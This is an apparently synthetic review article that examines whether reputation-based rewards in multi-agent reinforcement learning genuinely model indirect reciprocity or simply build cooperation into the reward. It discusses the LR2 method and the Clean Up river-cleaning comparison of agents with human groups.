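# Reputation Rewards in Multi-Agent Learning and the Risk of Building In the Result

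## Reputation, reward and the question at issue

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a numerical reward, and over time it shifts towards actions that have brought higher rewards. Researchers use the method to train machines that must share roads or tasks, and to model how animals and people come to cooperate.

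Much of this work concerns social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. Agents that learn independently in such situations usually end up defecting. Several research groups have made them cooperate by tying each agent's reward to its reputation, a shared score that records how others judge its past conduct.

The interpretation of these results is open to dispute. People benefit from a good reputation because others treat them better. The experiments may have reproduced that process in machines, or the designers may simply have rewarded the agents for cooperating.

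### The games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard social dilemma for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

In the donation game, a donor may pay a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. If two agents decide at the same moment whether to donate to each other, the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 5 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are:

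| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | −1 |
| Defect | 5 | 0 |

In either column, a player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, because defecting avoids the cost of cooperating. But if both players defect, each gets 0 instead of the 4 they would each get if both cooperated.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Its payoffs run R > T > P > S, for example:

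| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Here the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate and the best reply to a defector is to defect, so all-cooperate and all-defect are both stable. The question is which one the players reach. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 5p − 1 on average and defecting earns 3p, so cooperating is the better choice when p exceeds one half. The two tables differ only in the temptation payoff, which an agent earns by defecting against a cooperator. A designer who changes that payoff can therefore turn one game into the other, perhaps without meaning to.

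### How agents learn, and why they learn to defect

Many of the experiments use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each observation s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action there. After each step the agent corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next observation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking one at random.

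The designer must build any goal for the agent into the reward r. The update rule does not separate the environment reward (the game's own payoff) from anything the designer has added to it or multiplied it by. In this literature, a "self-interested" agent is one that learns only from its own environment reward.

When two such agents play the donation game above and the partner cooperates with probability p, the entry for cooperating settles near 5p − 1 and the entry for defecting near 5p. Defecting is ahead by 1 at every p, so each agent shifts towards it, even though both earn less as p falls. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the one-shot donation game, mutual defection is the only outcome in which every learner's preferred action is also its best reply, at any rate of exploration. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement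 Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) points to two further causes. Each agent learns as if the others would go on behaving as they do now, and early behaviour is so erratic that early experience is a poor guide to anyone's strategy.

Geng and colleagues found an exception in which agents with optimistic starting estimates can settle into mostly cooperating if they explore too little, with ε below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.55 in the example. Defecting would still give them a higher reward, but their estimates are wrong. A high cooperation rate at the end of training is therefore weak evidence on its own that anything has made cooperation worthwhile.

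### Indirect reciprocity

When the same two individuals keep meeting, each can repay the other's help. This is direct reciprocity, and it gives strangers little reason to help each other. Indirect reciprocity works through third parties. If A helps B and C sees it, A's reputation rises. Later D, who has never met A, helps A because of that reputation. A has then given up c to help B and received b from D.

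The chain depends on D. If nobody acts on the score, a good reputation brings A no payoff in the game, and A would have done better to refuse B. Indirect reciprocity therefore needs agents with a discriminating policy, meaning that they cooperate more with partners who have a good reputation than with those who have a bad one.

It also needs an assessment rule, or social norm, which turns an observed action into a reputation. Two rules recur in the experiments. Under image scoring, the reputation depends only on what the agent did. Under stern judging, which *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) named and analysed, it also depends on whom the agent did it to.

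| What the agent did | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | good | good |
| Helped a bad partner | good | bad |
| Refused a good partner | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad partner | bad | good |

Image scoring and stern judging differ only in how they assess actions toward partners with bad reputations, but those are the cases a discriminating policy has to handle differently. Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known defector damages its own reputation, because the rule does not distinguish punishment from exploitation. Under stern judging, the agent stays in good standing if it refuses and loses that standing if it cooperates.

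A good assessment rule does not guarantee cooperation. If everyone defects regardless of reputation, a lone agent gains nothing by starting to discriminate, so all-defect remains stable even under stern judging. Anastassacos and colleagues therefore describe reputation as turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where cooperation is sustainable but the agents still have to reach it.

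### Where reputation enters a learning system

Reputation can enter at three points: in what the agent observes, in what it is rewarded for, and in how it updates or explores.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had 500 Q-learners play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. A central rule assigned reputations. Each agent observed its own reputation and its partner's but received no reward for having a good one. The agents learned discriminating policies and came to cooperate under stern judging, but collapsed into mutual defection under image scoring. In the successful runs, discriminators and defectors competed at first, until enough agents discriminated to reach a tipping point and the population moved quickly to cooperation.

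Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, put reputation in the reward. Their agents sit on a square grid and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Cooperating raises an agent's score by one point and defecting lowers it by one, within a range of 0 to 100. With both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for training is

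(1 − λ) × game payoff + λ × own reputation

where λ is the size of the reputation reward. Cooperation rose with λ. At λ = 1, where the game payoff has dropped out of the reward altogether, defectors survived only in scattered spots. The agents observe nothing except their own previous action, so no agent can treat a neighbour differently on account of its reputation.

*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reputation in the learning process. An agent explores more when its reputation is below its neighbours' average and less when it is above. In the main experiments reputation was also part of the reward, which makes it hard to tell whether the exploration rule or the reward raised cooperation. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without reputation in the reward, and the exploration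 rule still raised cooperation relative to a fixed exploration rate. Restoring reputation to the reward raised cooperation markedly further.

The formula for the reward r shows whether reputation changes the reward more reliably than a model's description does. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents reputation as a signal that governs how agents weigh social information, and states that the model leaves the payoff structure alone. The payoff table is indeed unchanged, but agents learn from a blend of their own payoff and their neighbours' average payoff, and the neighbours' share grows with the reputation of the neighbourhood. In a neighbourhood of perfect reputation, an agent learns entirely from its neighbours' average payoff. This changes the reward, even though the weight depends on the neighbours' reputations and not on the agent's own.

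### Three claims from one experiment

Suppose a group of agents with a reputation reward learns to cooperate. The same rising curve can serve as evidence for three different claims.

The engineering claim is that rescaling each agent's payoff according to its reputation during training promotes cooperation. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) make this claim for their method, LR2, in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

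The mechanism claim is that reputation sustains cooperation among self-interested learners, who cooperate because others will treat them accordingly. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this claim in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using agents that learn only from environment reward. They object that a reputation reward assumes a high reputation is desirable, when agents ought to discover the value of a reputation themselves. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. They argue that the return on a good deed is hard to learn because it arrives only after other agents have judged the deed and changed their behaviour, and that reward designs bypass this difficulty.

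The third claim is that humans have a motive to seek a good reputation, and that agents with such a motive behave as humans do. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared learning agents with human groups in a game where players must stop harvesting apples to clean a shared river. Both agents and humans contributed more when players could identify each other than when they were anonymous. The researchers do not claim that their model is the only one that would fit, or that reputation must be what drives people in the game. They also note that reward terms of this general kind are often chosen by hand, using prior knowledge of how to get an agent to solve the task.

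Cooperation is built in if it follows from the reward function alone, even when no other agent responds to reputation. Researchers can test for this by giving every other agent a fixed policy that ignores all agents' records. If the remaining agent's best policy under its training reward is to cooperate, the result is built in. Cooperation may be the best policy against any such population, or only against one that already cooperates. In the second case, the designer has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, and the agents must still reach the better outcome.

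On this test, the cooperation that the reputation reward adds in Du and colleagues' model is built in. With a temptation payoff of 1.5, for example, an agent that always cooperates earns more in the long run than one that always defects once λ exceeds 0.25, even when all four neighbours can be exploited. This advantage doesn't depend on how other agents respond. Du and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of the learning signal, and the design is sound for that purpose. Although the effect is built in, it vanished when the learning rate was extremely small or the discount factor approached one, because the learners then failed to find the more rewarding policy. In Chiva Gil's experiment, by contrast, defecting is the best policy if the other agents ignore reputation, so cooperation there has to depend on their responses. LR2 is harder to classify because its agents observe reputations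 and also have their rewards rescaled by them.

The mechanism claim is the one that a built-in result threatens. If agents would cooperate with nobody responding to their reputations, their cooperation is no evidence that such responses sustain it. They may do so as well, but the experiment has not shown it. The engineering claim survives intact, because a designer who controls the reward and wants cooperation is free to pay for it. (Whether those agents go on cooperating among strangers, or after the payment stops, is another engineering question.)

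The risk of building in the result applies more narrowly to the claim about people. A model of a motive has to contain that motive, so including it in the reward is not a fault. But the resulting cooperation is then not evidence that people have the motive. That evidence has to come from behaviour the reward did not specify, such as the turn-taking at the river that Hughes and colleagues observed in both human and artificial groups.

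## The case for rewarding reputation directly

A designer could add reputations to a learning system by applying one assessment rule, such as stern judging, to every agent. Ren and colleagues object that the right rule varies with the environment and the population, so the designer would need to know a great deal about both in advance. In their method, LR2, each agent learns how to judge its neighbours while it learns whether to cooperate, and the judgements it receives rescale the reward it learns from.

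### Fixed rules and private judgements

Letting agents judge one another however they please works badly. In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, Xu, García and Handfield (2019) modelled populations playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the benefit of being helped was five times what the helper gave up. Each agent combined one of four ways of acting (always cooperate, always defect, help only the good, help only the bad) with one of 16 assessment rules, giving 64 possible strategies. Agents tended to copy others who earned more. Cooperation reached at most 7% of the level achieved under the best imposed rule, and only about 3% in populations of more than 50 agents. A large gap remained even when the benefit was very large relative to what the helper gave up. Xu and colleagues concluded that reputation probably needs an additional mechanism, or limits on the rules agents may adopt,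 to sustain cooperation.

Agents that share a rule can still disagree about who is good. Suppose A has seen B defect and C has not. Under stern judging, A refuses to help B and considers this right. C, who thinks well of B, sees the refusal and marks A as bad. If C later refuses A, anyone who thinks well of A will mark C as bad. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) calls this problem the punishment dilemma. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) write in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that such disagreements can spread until a population splits into camps that regard each other as bad, although everyone applies the same rule. They found that graded scores help. When agents kept whole-number scores instead of marking each other only as good or bad, four well-known rules held cooperation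 above 75% even with observers misreading one action in ten.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, showed how much depends on agreement. They considered a newcomer in a population whose members all follow one strategy but form statistically independent opinions. Apart from a constant, the newcomer's payoff is

(b × k − c) × the newcomer's rate of cooperation

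where k is the extra help that cooperating brings back. To get k, one multiplies two differences: how much likelier others are to help a good agent than a bad one, and how much likelier cooperating is than defecting to earn a good judgement. If bk exceeds c, the newcomer does best by always cooperating, and if bk is below c, by always defecting. It has no reason to discriminate, because its own opinion of a partner tells it nothing about what an observer thinks of that partner. Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative strategy is evolutionarily stable under these conditions. Stern judging does especially badly. With any error in judgement, their equations put opinions at half good and half bad, so cooperating is as likely to earn blame as praise and k is zero.

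Agents that do their own judging therefore need a reason to judge well and some pressure to agree, and LR2 tries to provide both.

### How LR2 works

Each LR2 agent has two small neural networks that learn separately. The agent uses one, the playing policy, to decide whether to cooperate, and the other, the judging policy, to rate its neighbours. The agents sit on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so each has four neighbours.

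In every round, an agent observes its own reputation and its neighbours', and the playing policy picks one action for all four games. The agent can respond to its neighbours' reputations as a group, but it cannot help one neighbour while refusing another. Its environment reward is the sum of the four payoffs.

Each neighbour's judging policy then gives the agent a mark between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). At the start the marks have no fixed meaning, and no rule tells the judges that cooperation deserves a high one. The agent's reputation P is a running average:

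new P = m × old P + (1 − m) × average of the neighbours' latest marks

(P stood earlier for the payoff from mutual defection, which is 0 in all of LR2's games.) The weight m sets how slowly reputations change. If m were 0.9, for example, four zeros would lower an agent's perfect reputation to 0.9, and four more would lower it to 0.81.

The reputation then enters the reward that trains the playing policy:

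training reward = [β + (1 − β)P] × environment reward

Here β is the weight on the unscaled environment reward. At β = 1, reputation has no effect and the agent learns from its game payoff alone. At β = 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 1 learns from its full payoff, and an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from 60% of it. Ren and colleagues found more cooperation at lower values of β. The difference exists only in the training signal and isn't taken from any neighbour's payoff.

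Training the judging policy is harder, because a mark has no effect until the agent that received it has learned from it. Ren and colleagues adapted a method from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), in which agents learn to reward one another. In one of the paper's games, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. The first agent could solve the problem by giving the other agent 2 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this, because it credits an action only with what follows in the same episode, and the recipient may need many episodes to change its behaviour.

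Yang and colleagues therefore let the recipient update first and then have everyone play again. The algorithm calculates how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's update, and how that would have changed the giver's payoff in the replay. It adjusts the giver's payments accordingly. They proved that two agents using an idealised version of the method converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

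LR2 puts marks in the place of payments. After the playing policies have updated and the agents have played again, the algorithm compares what a judge earned from each neighbour with its average over all of them. It shifts the judge's marks in the direction that would have improved the result. (As printed, the formula adds the comparisons for all the neighbours together, which always gives zero, so it makes sense only for one neighbour at a time.)

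When T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, a judge that cooperates with three cooperators and one defector earns 1 from each cooperator and −0.3 from the defector. It would gain 1.3 if the defector cooperated instead. A judge that defects would gain the same amount, because it would earn the temptation payoff from that neighbour instead of nothing. Cooperators and defectors therefore both benefit from marks that push their neighbours towards cooperation, which gives agents a reason to judge well whether or not they cooperate themselves.

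The pressure to agree comes from a penalty that LR2 subtracts, equal to μ times the squared differences between a judge's mark for a neighbour and the marks that the neighbour's other partners gave it. LR2 does not penalize judges for giving marks, whereas Yang and colleagues penalize the giver for the rewards it gives. Ren and colleagues tried six values of μ from 0 to 1 and found the most cooperation at 0.2 for every temptation payoff they tested. At the highest payoff, T = 1.37, μ = 1 gave the worst result of the six, perhaps because judges matched one another's marks before any of them had learned which marks were useful.

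### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues ran 400 agents for 10,000 episodes of 20 rounds each, starting every episode with random actions and random reputations. They repeated each experiment five times and averaged cooperation over the last ten episodes. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0, varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, and mapped the cooperation rate for each combination. The baseline agents observed their neighbours' previous actions, had no reputations, and learned from the environment reward alone.

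In the Prisoner's Dilemma part of the map, the baseline agents rarely cooperated. Even at S = 0, where an exploited cooperator loses nothing, they cooperated less than 25% of the time. LR2 agents cooperated over a much larger area, in places even at T = 2, and a sharp boundary separated almost full cooperation from almost full defection. At T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, the cooperation rate was 98% for LR2 agents and 0% for baseline agents. LR2 also made a large difference in the stag hunt. At T = 0.9 and S = −0.1, baseline agents cooperated 10% of the time and LR2 agents always did.

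The baseline lacks both the reputations and the rescaled reward, so the map does not show which of them increased cooperation. Agents that observed reputations but learned from unscaled payoffs cooperated more than the baseline, but over a much smaller area than LR2 agents. Ren and colleagues also tried fixed assessment rules on the grid. LR2 produced far more cooperation than stern judging and slightly more than image scoring. But at the two highest temptation payoffs, it produced less than simple standing, a rule under which an agent earns a bad reputation only by refusing a good partner.

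Cooperation typically dipped at the start of training, rose to a peak, and then either held or slowly declined. At first, the judges had not learned to give defectors bad reputations, and defection earned a higher training reward than cooperation. As the judges learned to do this, cooperation came to earn more. By the end, defectors had average reputations below 0.1 at every temptation payoff tested. Judges were less ready to give cooperators good reputations, which averaged about 0.75 at T = 1.37.

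The agents had thus learned to tell cooperators from defectors without a rule from the designer, which is the best evidence for the builders' view that standards of judgement can develop alongside cooperation. The learned standard may be as simple as image scoring, which would separate the two groups in the same way. The averages do not show whether judges excused an agent for refusing to cooperate among neighbours with bad reputations, as stern judging would.

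The results depend heavily on how many partners an agent has. Ren and colleagues reran LR2 on two other networks, and in populations without a fixed network, where agents face a set number of opponents per round. The cooperation rates were:

| Partners | T = 1.30 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 fixed neighbours | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4 fixed neighbours (main design) | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 8 fixed neighbours | 0.01 | 0.00 |
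| 1 opponent per round, no network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 opponents per round, no network | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 8 opponents per round, no network | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The main design's rate of 0.82 is lower than the 0.98 quoted above for the same temptation payoff. The most likely reason is a slightly harsher S of −0.33, which the other runs in this range used. If so, LR2 was close to the harshest payoffs under which it can sustain cooperation.

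LR2 can produce cooperation without clusters of cooperators, though clusters may help cooperators survive on the grid. Ren and colleagues credit part of LR2's success to clustering, in which cooperators end up next to one another and mostly share the benefits among themselves. Their snapshots of the grid at T = 1.33 show defectors spreading at first and compact groups of cooperators growing later. But agents without a fixed network have no lasting neighbours and so cannot form clusters. With four opponents, these agents cooperated 98% of the time at a temptation payoff where agents on the grid cooperated 15% of the time.

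With eight partners, cooperation vanished whether or not there was a network. The reward formula was the same, so including reputation in the reward does not guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate. One plausible cause is that each judge's mark makes up an eighth of the average instead of a quarter, so a single judge has less effect on its neighbour's learning and the algorithm has a weaker signal for improving the marks. That would fit the suggestion by Ren and colleagues that large sets of opponents dilute the effect.

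### Reputation rewards as engineering

Some designers use reputation to decide whose judgement should count. In *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping*, Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025) trained hunters on a grid to catch prey while saving battery power. The hunters have to work together because they must surround a prey completely to catch it, but moving drains each hunter's own battery.

Each hunter's training reward is its own reward plus the average assessment from the four nearby hunters with the highest reputations. An assessment is the neighbour's prediction error, the quantity in square brackets in the Q-learning rule. A further term rewards hunters for moving to where they can see more of the other hunters. A hunter's reputation combines trust, which is a running record of whether it cooperated with others, with competence, which rises as its prediction errors shrink. A good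 reputation gives a hunter influence over what others learn but adds nothing to its own reward.

With 20 hunters on a 13 by 13 grid, the full method produced 78% more reward than independent Q-learning and 16% more than an earlier method that uses peer evaluations without the filter. The number of prey caught is a safer measure because added rewards can't inflate it. In another setting, the best results were 96 prey for the full method, 90 for peer evaluation and 64 for independent learners. The advantage over peer evaluation is therefore modest, and the term for staying together may account for some of it. The filter seems to help, since a version without it learned more slowly. Admitting four assessors also worked better than admitting two, six, eight or ten.

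Ren and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as a case where learning agents must share a resource. An operator who wants less congestion has little reason to care whether vehicles give way because other vehicles will treat them better or because training rewarded them for it. A built-in result may even be preferable. In Chiva Gil's experiment, where reputation was not part of the reward, cooperation rose sharply only after enough agents had begun to discriminate. If the reward favours cooperation whatever the others do, there is no such threshold, and the designer can work out in advance which policy the agents ought to learn.

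Rewarding cooperation itself, without reputation, would be simpler still. The best argument for using reputation is that a designer may not know which acts count as cooperative in a complicated environment. The agents affected by those acts can learn this from their own payoffs, and LR2 converts what they learn into a reward for the agent responsible. Training every agent on the group's total reward would also avoid the need to define cooperation, but Yang and colleagues argue that this scales poorly to large populations and that self-interested parties may not accept it.

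LR2's own games hardly test this advantage, because agents have only two actions and one of them always benefits the neighbours. Yang and colleagues gave learned payments a harder test in a river-cleaning game like the one Hughes and colleagues used, and the agents reached a near-optimal division of labour. Ren and colleagues propose to extend LR2 to Melting Pot, a collection of more complex multi-agent games.

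The engineering case also assumes that the designer controls how every agent learns. When Ren and colleagues replaced a tenth of the population with agents that put their payoffs ahead of reputation, cooperation fell sharply.

### The stronger claim

Ren and colleagues also say their findings support the view that reputations can promote cooperation through indirect reciprocity, even when agents judge privately and no institution enforces a rule. They add that LR2 offers a way to predict how reputation and cooperation develop together in a population.

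In LR2, each neighbour forms its own judgement of an agent, but the algorithm averages these judgements into a single reputation that all the agent's neighbours can observe and act on. In Murase and Hilbe's model, disagreement does harm because agents act on their own opinions. Pooling the opinions removes much of this problem in LR2, even without the penalty for disagreement. LR2's success therefore gives limited support to the idea that reputation can work where people hold separate views of one another.

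Ren and colleagues' explanation for the cooperation is also hard to reconcile with indirect reciprocity. They write that rescaled rewards lead agents to adopt "myopic best responses" that improve the collective outcome. A myopic best response is the action with the highest immediate reward, whereas in indirect reciprocity an agent accepts a loss now because third parties will treat it better later. A bad reputation in LR2 may have later consequences, since neighbours observe it and can respond by defecting. But it also lowers the agent's training reward immediately, even if no neighbour responds. Either effect could produce the cooperation rates and final reputations that the experiments found.

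## The case for treating the reward as a model of a human motive

LR2 immediately penalizes an agent for having a bad reputation. This penalty is a flaw in a test of indirect reciprocity, but for researchers who want to model people, it may be a hypothesis about human motives. The economist Postlewaite (1997) observes in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* that people in virtually every society care about others' opinion of them. An agent that learns partly from its own standing may therefore model a person better than one that learns only from its payoff in the game.

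Hughes and colleagues call a reward term of this kind an intrinsic motivation. They acknowledge that it is mathematically the same as a bonus that a designer adds to steer training, but the interpretation differs because the term represents a drive inside the person. The model's value therefore depends on how well it predicts behaviour that the reward did not specify.

Their study of the river-cleaning game Clean Up is a serious attempt to meet that standard. McKee, Hughes and colleagues first released it in 2021 as *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, and Hughes and others revised it in 2025. Both versions report the same experiments and statistics but describe one important detail differently.

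### The river and the orchard

Five players share a grid of 23 by 16 squares, with an orchard in one part and a river in another. They score points by collecting apples. Pollution builds up in the river at random, and the more there is, the more slowly apples regrow. In the agents' version, apples stop regrowing once pollution covers 32% of the river. A player can clear pollution with a cleaning tool but has to leave the orchard to do so, while everyone who stays behind benefits. Players can also fine one another. Human players lost 4 points for issuing a fine and 40 for receiving one.

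To check that the game was a social dilemma for people, the researchers counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps of a 2,000-step episode as a cooperator. The average number of apples a person collected was:

| | Other four cooperate | Other four defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 372 | 150 |
| Defects | 466 | 110 |

Free riders did well when the rest of their group cleaned. But a lone cleaner collected more apples than people did in groups where nobody cleaned much, so defecting was not always the better choice. Hughes and colleagues define a social dilemma more loosely, requiring only that defecting be the better choice in some cases. These figures come from people's own choices, so they don't prove that cleaning caused the higher score, but they suggest that some cleaning was in a person's own interest, even without any concern for reputation.

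The human experiment had 120 participants in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike and each person saw only their own bar. The researchers paid participants according to their scores.

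For the model, the researchers trained 120 agents for the identifiable condition and another 120 for the anonymous one. Each agent had its own neural network, saw the part of the grid around it as an image, and learned from 100 million steps of play in randomly drawn groups. The researchers then stopped the learning and had 24 groups from each population play seven episodes.

### The motive as a formula

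The motive the researchers modeled comes from competitive altruism, a theory that people compete to appear more generous than their peers. One common explanation is that generosity is an investment, because others will offer benefits to keep a generous person in the group. The other is that generosity is a signal, like a peacock's tail, that only a high-quality partner can produce.

The reward in the model is

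training reward = environment reward − λ₁ × shortfall − λ₂ × excess

The shortfall is how far an agent's recent cleaning lies below the group's average, and the excess is how far it lies above, so at least one is always zero. For each agent, the researchers drew a weight on the shortfall, λ₁, between 2.4 and 3.0, and a weight on the excess, λ₂, between 0.16 and 0.20. They interpret the larger penalty, on the shortfall, as an aversion to having a worse reputation than others, and the smaller one, on the excess, as an aversion to being exploited.

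An agent's recent cleaning is a running score. At every step the score shrinks by 3%, and it rises by 1 if the agent cleaned. Without further cleaning, half of it is gone after about 23 steps. Suppose four agents have a score of 5 and the fifth has 0. The average is 4, and with λ₁ = 2.7 the fifth agent loses 10.8 in that step. If instead the fifth agent has 5 and the others have 0, the average is 1, and with λ₂ = 0.18 it loses only 0.72. (These amounts can't be on the same scale as the apples. An agent in the identifiable condition earned about 120 points in a whole episode, and Hughes and colleagues report that the penalties were small by comparison once training had converged, so they presumably rescaled the scores.)

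The formula fits the theory only loosely. Competitive altruists try to outdo one another, but these agents lose reward for cleaning more than average as well as for cleaning less. An agent avoids both penalties only by matching the average, so the formula describes a wish to keep up with the group more than a wish to stand out.

Reputation in the model is also a narrow quantity, the agent's own recent cleaning relative to the group's. It resembles image scoring in that only the agent's own acts count. Other agents can see the scores in the identifiable condition and could respond to them, but the penalties apply whether or not anyone does. Agents cannot choose partners in the game, so the benefits predicted by competitive altruism, such as a place in a better group, do not exist there, and the reward term has to stand in for them.

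The reward builds in an extra incentive to clean only for an agent whose group already cleans. If the other four agents clean regularly regardless of what it does, it loses reward by free riding. If they never clean, the penalties give it no reason to start, and the smaller penalty slightly discourages it.

### More cleaning when others can see

Each of the study's four main measures changed in the same direction for agents as for people. Each pair of figures in the table shows the group average in the anonymous condition, followed by the average in the identifiable condition. The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation remaining within them, so a larger value means a clearer difference. All eight differences had p-values below 0.0001.

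| | Agents | F | People | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 → 422 | 1,090.7 | 337 → 396 | 199.4 |
| Group score | 339 → 604 | 2,030.3 | 982 → 1,227 | 89.4 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 → 0.75 | 758.3 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 29.4 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 → 0.42 | 432.0 | 0.42 → 0.36 | 138.4 |

The agents' episodes were half as long as the people's and their apples grew at different rates, so only the changes are comparable. The agents' F statistics also look more decisive than they are. They cover variation between groups and episodes but not between trained populations, because the researchers trained only one population for each condition.

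Anonymity had a much larger effect on agents than on people. Anonymous groups of agents cleaned 29% less and scored 44% less than identifiable ones, while anonymous groups of people cleaned 15% less and scored 20% less. Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in this setting, but that is an overstatement, since people's cleaning fell from 396 steps to 337.

The increase in cleaning is a discovery about behaviour in people, but in the agents it follows closely from the assumption built into the reward, because agents that lose reward for visibly lagging behind should clean more when they can see that they are lagging. How closely it follows depends on what the researchers changed when they made the agents anonymous. If they hid the other agents' records but left the reward alone, the result would show how agents with a fixed motive respond to information. If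 they changed the reward as well, the result compares two different motives.

Making agents anonymous changed their reward. According to the supplement to the 2021 version, an anonymous agent received no information about cleaning by others more than nine squares away, and that cleaning did not count towards the average in the penalty formula. An agent eating apples far from the river could miss most of the cleaning there. It would then compare itself with an average that was too low, and its penalty for free riding would shrink or disappear.

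The 2025 version states instead that "substantial noise" corrupted the information about contributions that each agent uses to calculate its penalties. Noise would have a different effect. Suppose it affected only the other agents' scores, and was so large that an agent appeared to be below average half the time whatever it did. Raising its score by one unit relative to the average would then reduce the agent's penalty by 2.7 half the time and increase it by 0.18 the other half, an average reduction of 1.26. This incentive is weaker than a lagging agent's in the identifiable condition, but it would exist even in a group where nobody else cleaned. The statistics in the two versions are identical, so both presumably describe the same runs, and "noise" may be a loose term for the missing observations.

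On either description, anonymity weakened the penalty for lagging behind, and the agents learned with the weaker penalty from the start. The difference between 299 and 422 steps is therefore largely a comparison of two reward functions. Weakening the penalty isn't unreasonable as a model of people, who can hardly feel ashamed of lagging if they don't know they are. But the model's agreement with people on the effect of anonymity is only weak evidence for the model, because the researchers built most of that effect into the reward.

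### Turn-taking and territories

A better test is how the groups organised the work. Neither penalty depends on the order in which agents clean or where they do it. A group could keep the river clean by rotating the job or by giving each member a stretch of water. McKee and colleagues presented the arrangement the model's agents adopted as a new prediction, and its agreement with human behaviour as the crucial test.

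The turn-taking score is an average over all visits to the river. Each visit is scored by how many visits other players have made since that player's last one, with 0 for none, 0.25 for one, and so on up to 1 for four or more. The average is 0 if one player does all the cleaning and 1 if all five go in strict rotation.

The agents' score rose from 0.56 to 0.75 and the people's from 0.58 to 0.62. In each case, groups with higher scores also tended to collect more apples. Both results match the prediction, but chance produces a fairly high score. If five players visited the river equally often in random order, the average would be (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ÷ 4, or about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored well above that, but the people barely exceeded it. The people's small increase could have come from sharing the work more evenly, without attention to whose turn it was. The evidence that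 human groups "solve the problem via turn-taking" is therefore much weaker than the p-value suggests.

The reward formula also favours rotation, though it has no explicit term for it. Because the cleaning score fades quickly, an agent that has been eating for a while falls below the average and incurs the larger penalty, while one that has just cleaned is above the average and incurs the smaller one. The agent that cleaned longest ago therefore has the most to gain from cleaning next. If the score never faded, agents would have much less incentive to alternate within an episode.

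Territoriality measures how little the players' paths in the river overlapped. When all five players enter the river, the score is 1 divided by the average number of players who visited each square. The agents' scores correspond to roughly 1.7 players per square in the anonymous condition and 2.4 in the identifiable one. The human scores correspond to about 2.4 and 2.8. Players who spend longer cleaning cover more of the river, so the extra cleaning would explain some of the extra overlap in the identifiable condition.

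The predictions are still some evidence because they could have failed. McKee and colleagues note that earlier agents in Clean Up had developed strategies based on space or on time, depending on the motive their designers gave them. If the reputation motive had led agents to form territories, they would have matched the human groups poorly. Instead, the agents' behavior changed in the same direction as the human groups' on both measures, although their turn-taking changed more.

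It is less clear that reputation produced the turn-taking. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking emerged because it is easy to learn. A cleaner walking back to the orchard reliably signals to the others that pollution is about to rise and someone else should go. Territories are hard to discover because randomly moving agents rarely stay in separate patches long enough to learn that doing so helps. This explanation would apply to agents with any reason to clean, not just reputation.

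### Other explanations for the human results

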